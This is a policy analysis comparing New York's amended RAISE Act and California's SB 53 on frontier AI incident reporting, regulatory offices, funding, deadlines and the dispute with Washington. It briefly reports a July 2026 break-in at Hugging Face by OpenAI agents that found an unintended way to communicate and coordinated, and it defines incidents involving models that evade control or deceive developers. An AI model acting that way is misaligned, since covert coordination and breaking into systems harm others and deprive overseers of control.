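| Money | $10.4 million in the state budget, then charges on large developers | No charges on developers |
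| Powers of the host | Writes rules, registers large developers, fines them for registration failures | Receives and shares reports |
| Moved in | DFS staff who already worked on technology | Nothing |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Highest penalty in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million per violation |

The two laws use the same thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

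### What counts as a catastrophe, and what developers must report

The amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to," over 50 people, or to "more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

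- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

California's statute uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere and from lawful activity by the federal government.

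Developers must report a narrower category of incidents. In New York, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, the incident can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the model's behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The reporting rules in New York's RAISE Act could leave out incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Keshav Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, reports that the OpenAI agents behind the break-in had found an unintended way to communicate and worked together. If the Act had been in force, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the break-in because nobody was injured and the agents had not deceived the company.

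New York might then have learned of the danger from the summaries that large developers must send the office every three months. These cover any assessments the developers have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This duty fits the July incident better than the incident rule does, because most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

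### New York's office in the Department of Financial Services

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). By then she had agreed changes with legislators, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

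Under the December text, incident reports went to the state's homeland security and emergency division, which is similar to the California office that receives such reports. The maximum penalty for a first violation was $10 million, according to Alston & Bird. The amendment moved the reports to the financial regulator and cut that maximum to $1 million.

The amended statute describes the office in one sentence of its definitions and sets no qualifications or fixed term for its head. The federal FRONTIER Act is just as brief about its under secretary, but New York's law gives its office a more secure income. Hochul named the office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Her plan, described in National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026), gives it a wider job than the RAISE Act does, including coordinating policy on social media,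 chatbots and pricing algorithms. DIGIT will start with frontier developers, but its staff may later have to divide their attention between those developers' reports and complaints about children's apps.

Under the RAISE Act, the office has four main duties:

- It receives incident reports from developers and the public. It must review the developers' reports and may review the public's.
- It collects the quarterly summaries. DFS wants them within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
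- It registers large developers, which must disclose their main owners and renew their statements at least every two years, and it publishes a list of them.
- It reports to the governor and legislative leaders each year from 1 January 2028, with anonymised information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the law.

The office can write rules to carry out the act, and these can require developers to report or publish more than the act itself requires. It cannot set its own safety standard for models, test them or stop a release. Large developers must instead write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks.

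A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. A company that refused to file for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share, which is very little for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

The attorney general can seek the larger penalties, for example when a large developer conceals an incident or violates its own framework. This part of the act does not apply to smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

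In September 2026, DIGIT hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). As deputy director, he will oversee the start of the RAISE Act. Technology and cybersecurity staff at DFS were already working on the law, and more full-time employees were due to join over the following weeks and months (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*).

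The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act, which Cristy Phillips would lead and which was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). By early December, New York had also published filing instructions, but developers did not yet have to send the state incident reports.

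### How developers pay for the New York office

New York's budget includes $10.4 million to build computer systems and hire a team for the RAISE Act, according to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua. That is slightly more than CAISI's annual appropriation, although DIGIT does not test models. As of September, the state had not announced how many people the office would employ.

Once the act takes effect, DFS will divide the office's operating costs among the large developers in "pro rata shares". These costs can include indirect ones, such as part of the department's overheads. The statute does not specify what the shares should be proportional to, which could greatly affect what each developer pays. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five developers register. Equal shares would be $2 million each, but if DFS used revenue, a company with half of the group's total revenue would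 pay $5 million.

Only a few companies will pay, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. If one of the five companies in the example left New York, equal shares for the other four would rise to $2.5 million each. Each company will therefore have a reason to question the office's budget.

Developers pay for the office, but unlike a private auditor, it does not have to compete for their business, because a developer that operates in New York cannot choose a more lenient office. The charges on developers cover the whole cost of administering the law, while the FRONTIER Act's fees would cover only registration.

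### California's emergency agency

California considered a specialised office first. An early version of SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The division could have charged developers fees, but the legislature would have had to appropriate the money before the division could spend it, according to the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

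SB 53 creates no such division and sets no such fees, so Cal OES must fund the work from the money the legislature gives it. The law also splits the work among several bodies. Cal OES receives the reports, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a consortium in another agency plans a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES, according to McGuireWoods (2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York has the same 24-hour rule, and in both states developers may send the urgent warning to the police or another public safety agency.

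A developer that discovered a less urgent incident at noon on 1 March would have until noon on 4 March to tell New York, but until 16 March to tell California. New York's reporting period begins once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the developer cannot wait for its investigation to finish.

Large developers also send Cal OES quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models. A developer can set a different reasonable schedule by writing to the agency, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A developer in California could therefore choose a six-month schedule, and the state would have to argue that it was unreasonable. In New York, the office has to agree to the change.

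Cal OES and the attorney general may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, appropriate state agencies and the federal government. The public cannot obtain the reports through the state's records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Cal OES must publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports each year from 2027.

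### A financial supervisor or an emergency agency

DFS regulates about 3,000 banks, insurers, virtual currency companies and other firms, according to *DFS Superintendent Harris FY24 Budget Testimony*. *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) reports that state officials justified choosing DFS by citing its experience with complex, high-risk industries. Its staff know how to register a company, trace its owners, handle confidential filings and write detailed rules. They can also compare a company's filings over time, which should help them notice when a quarterly summary has become vaguer.

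The RAISE Act does not give DIGIT the power to examine AI developers as DFS examines banks. A bank examiner can inspect the records behind a bank's report, but DIGIT has to rely mostly on what the developer sends. DFS also has less reason than a weapons laboratory or a health agency to employ people who can judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work.

DFS's connections with other financial regulators could help states share confidential AI reports. Keshav Narayan proposes doing this over a platform that financial regulators already use, which would not need new legislation. The RAISE Act lets the office pass reports to other government bodies, but New York cannot exempt those reports from another state's public records law, so the receiving state would need its own confidentiality protections.

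Cal OES is better placed than New York's financial regulator to act on a warning. If an AI-driven cyberattack threatened a water system, Cal OES could alert local officials and help them respond. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the reporting system as a way to track severe events and address them in time. California's 15-day deadline undercuts that purpose, since Cal OES may hear about an incident long after New York's regulator does.

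The quarterly summaries suit an emergency agency less well, because someone has to read a developer's reasoning, notice what is missing and ask for more, often when nothing has gone wrong. Cal OES may find it hard to spare people for that work during a bad wildfire season.

Both states would need federal help with the most dangerous cases. A state cannot give its employees federal security clearances or make the Energy Department's laboratories share nuclear secrets with them. If a developer reported that its model might have revealed part of a weapon design, neither office could check the model's output against classified data. The offices also could not impose export controls, which are a federal power. They could send the report to federal agencies, but those agencies would not have to act on it.

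### The dispute with Washington

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. According to Best Law Firms' *Federal Push for Uniform AI Rules Collides with New York’s Rewrite*, the order uses several kinds of pressure:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws.
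- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national standard for AI reporting and disclosure.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deception overrides state rules that make models alter truthful answers.
- States with conflicting laws could lose some federal broadband money.

The trade commission's part has little to do with New York's and California's frontier laws, which require companies to file reports and do not regulate how models answer. A national reporting standard would overlap with those laws much more directly. The broadband threat could also influence legislators without a court ruling.

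JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says the order does not itself displace state law. To displace it, the federal government would need further agency action or a court case, in which it could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with federal policy. The policy argument is weak while Congress has not passed a law for the states to contradict. In November 2026, New York was still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act on schedule.

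The White House mainly objects that companies will face conflicting rules in different states. An official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". The Center for Data Innovation's *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) also argues that separate state regimes for much the same risks create friction.

New York and California have duplicated some work, but a developer can obey both laws. Morrison Foerster found that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's. The burden on developers would grow if other states added their own forms and charges. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies bills with similar aims in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

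Hochul defends the state's role by pointing to federal inaction, and has called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". New York's legislators had given a more practical reason in the act's findings. Although the big developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, the legislators found that some companies' information was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public.

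Under the RAISE Act, if the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least roughly as strict as New York's, the office can let developers follow the federal rules instead, provided they send New York a copy of each report. CounselStack's text of California's law has a similar arrangement. This would remove most of the duplication in incident reporting while keeping the states informed.

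New York may soon give regulators more authority over how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limit the computing power that AI companies use, under a proposal described in *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The federal government would probably find a limit on computing power easier to challenge in court than a duty to file reports, because a limit could change the models that a company offers in every other state.
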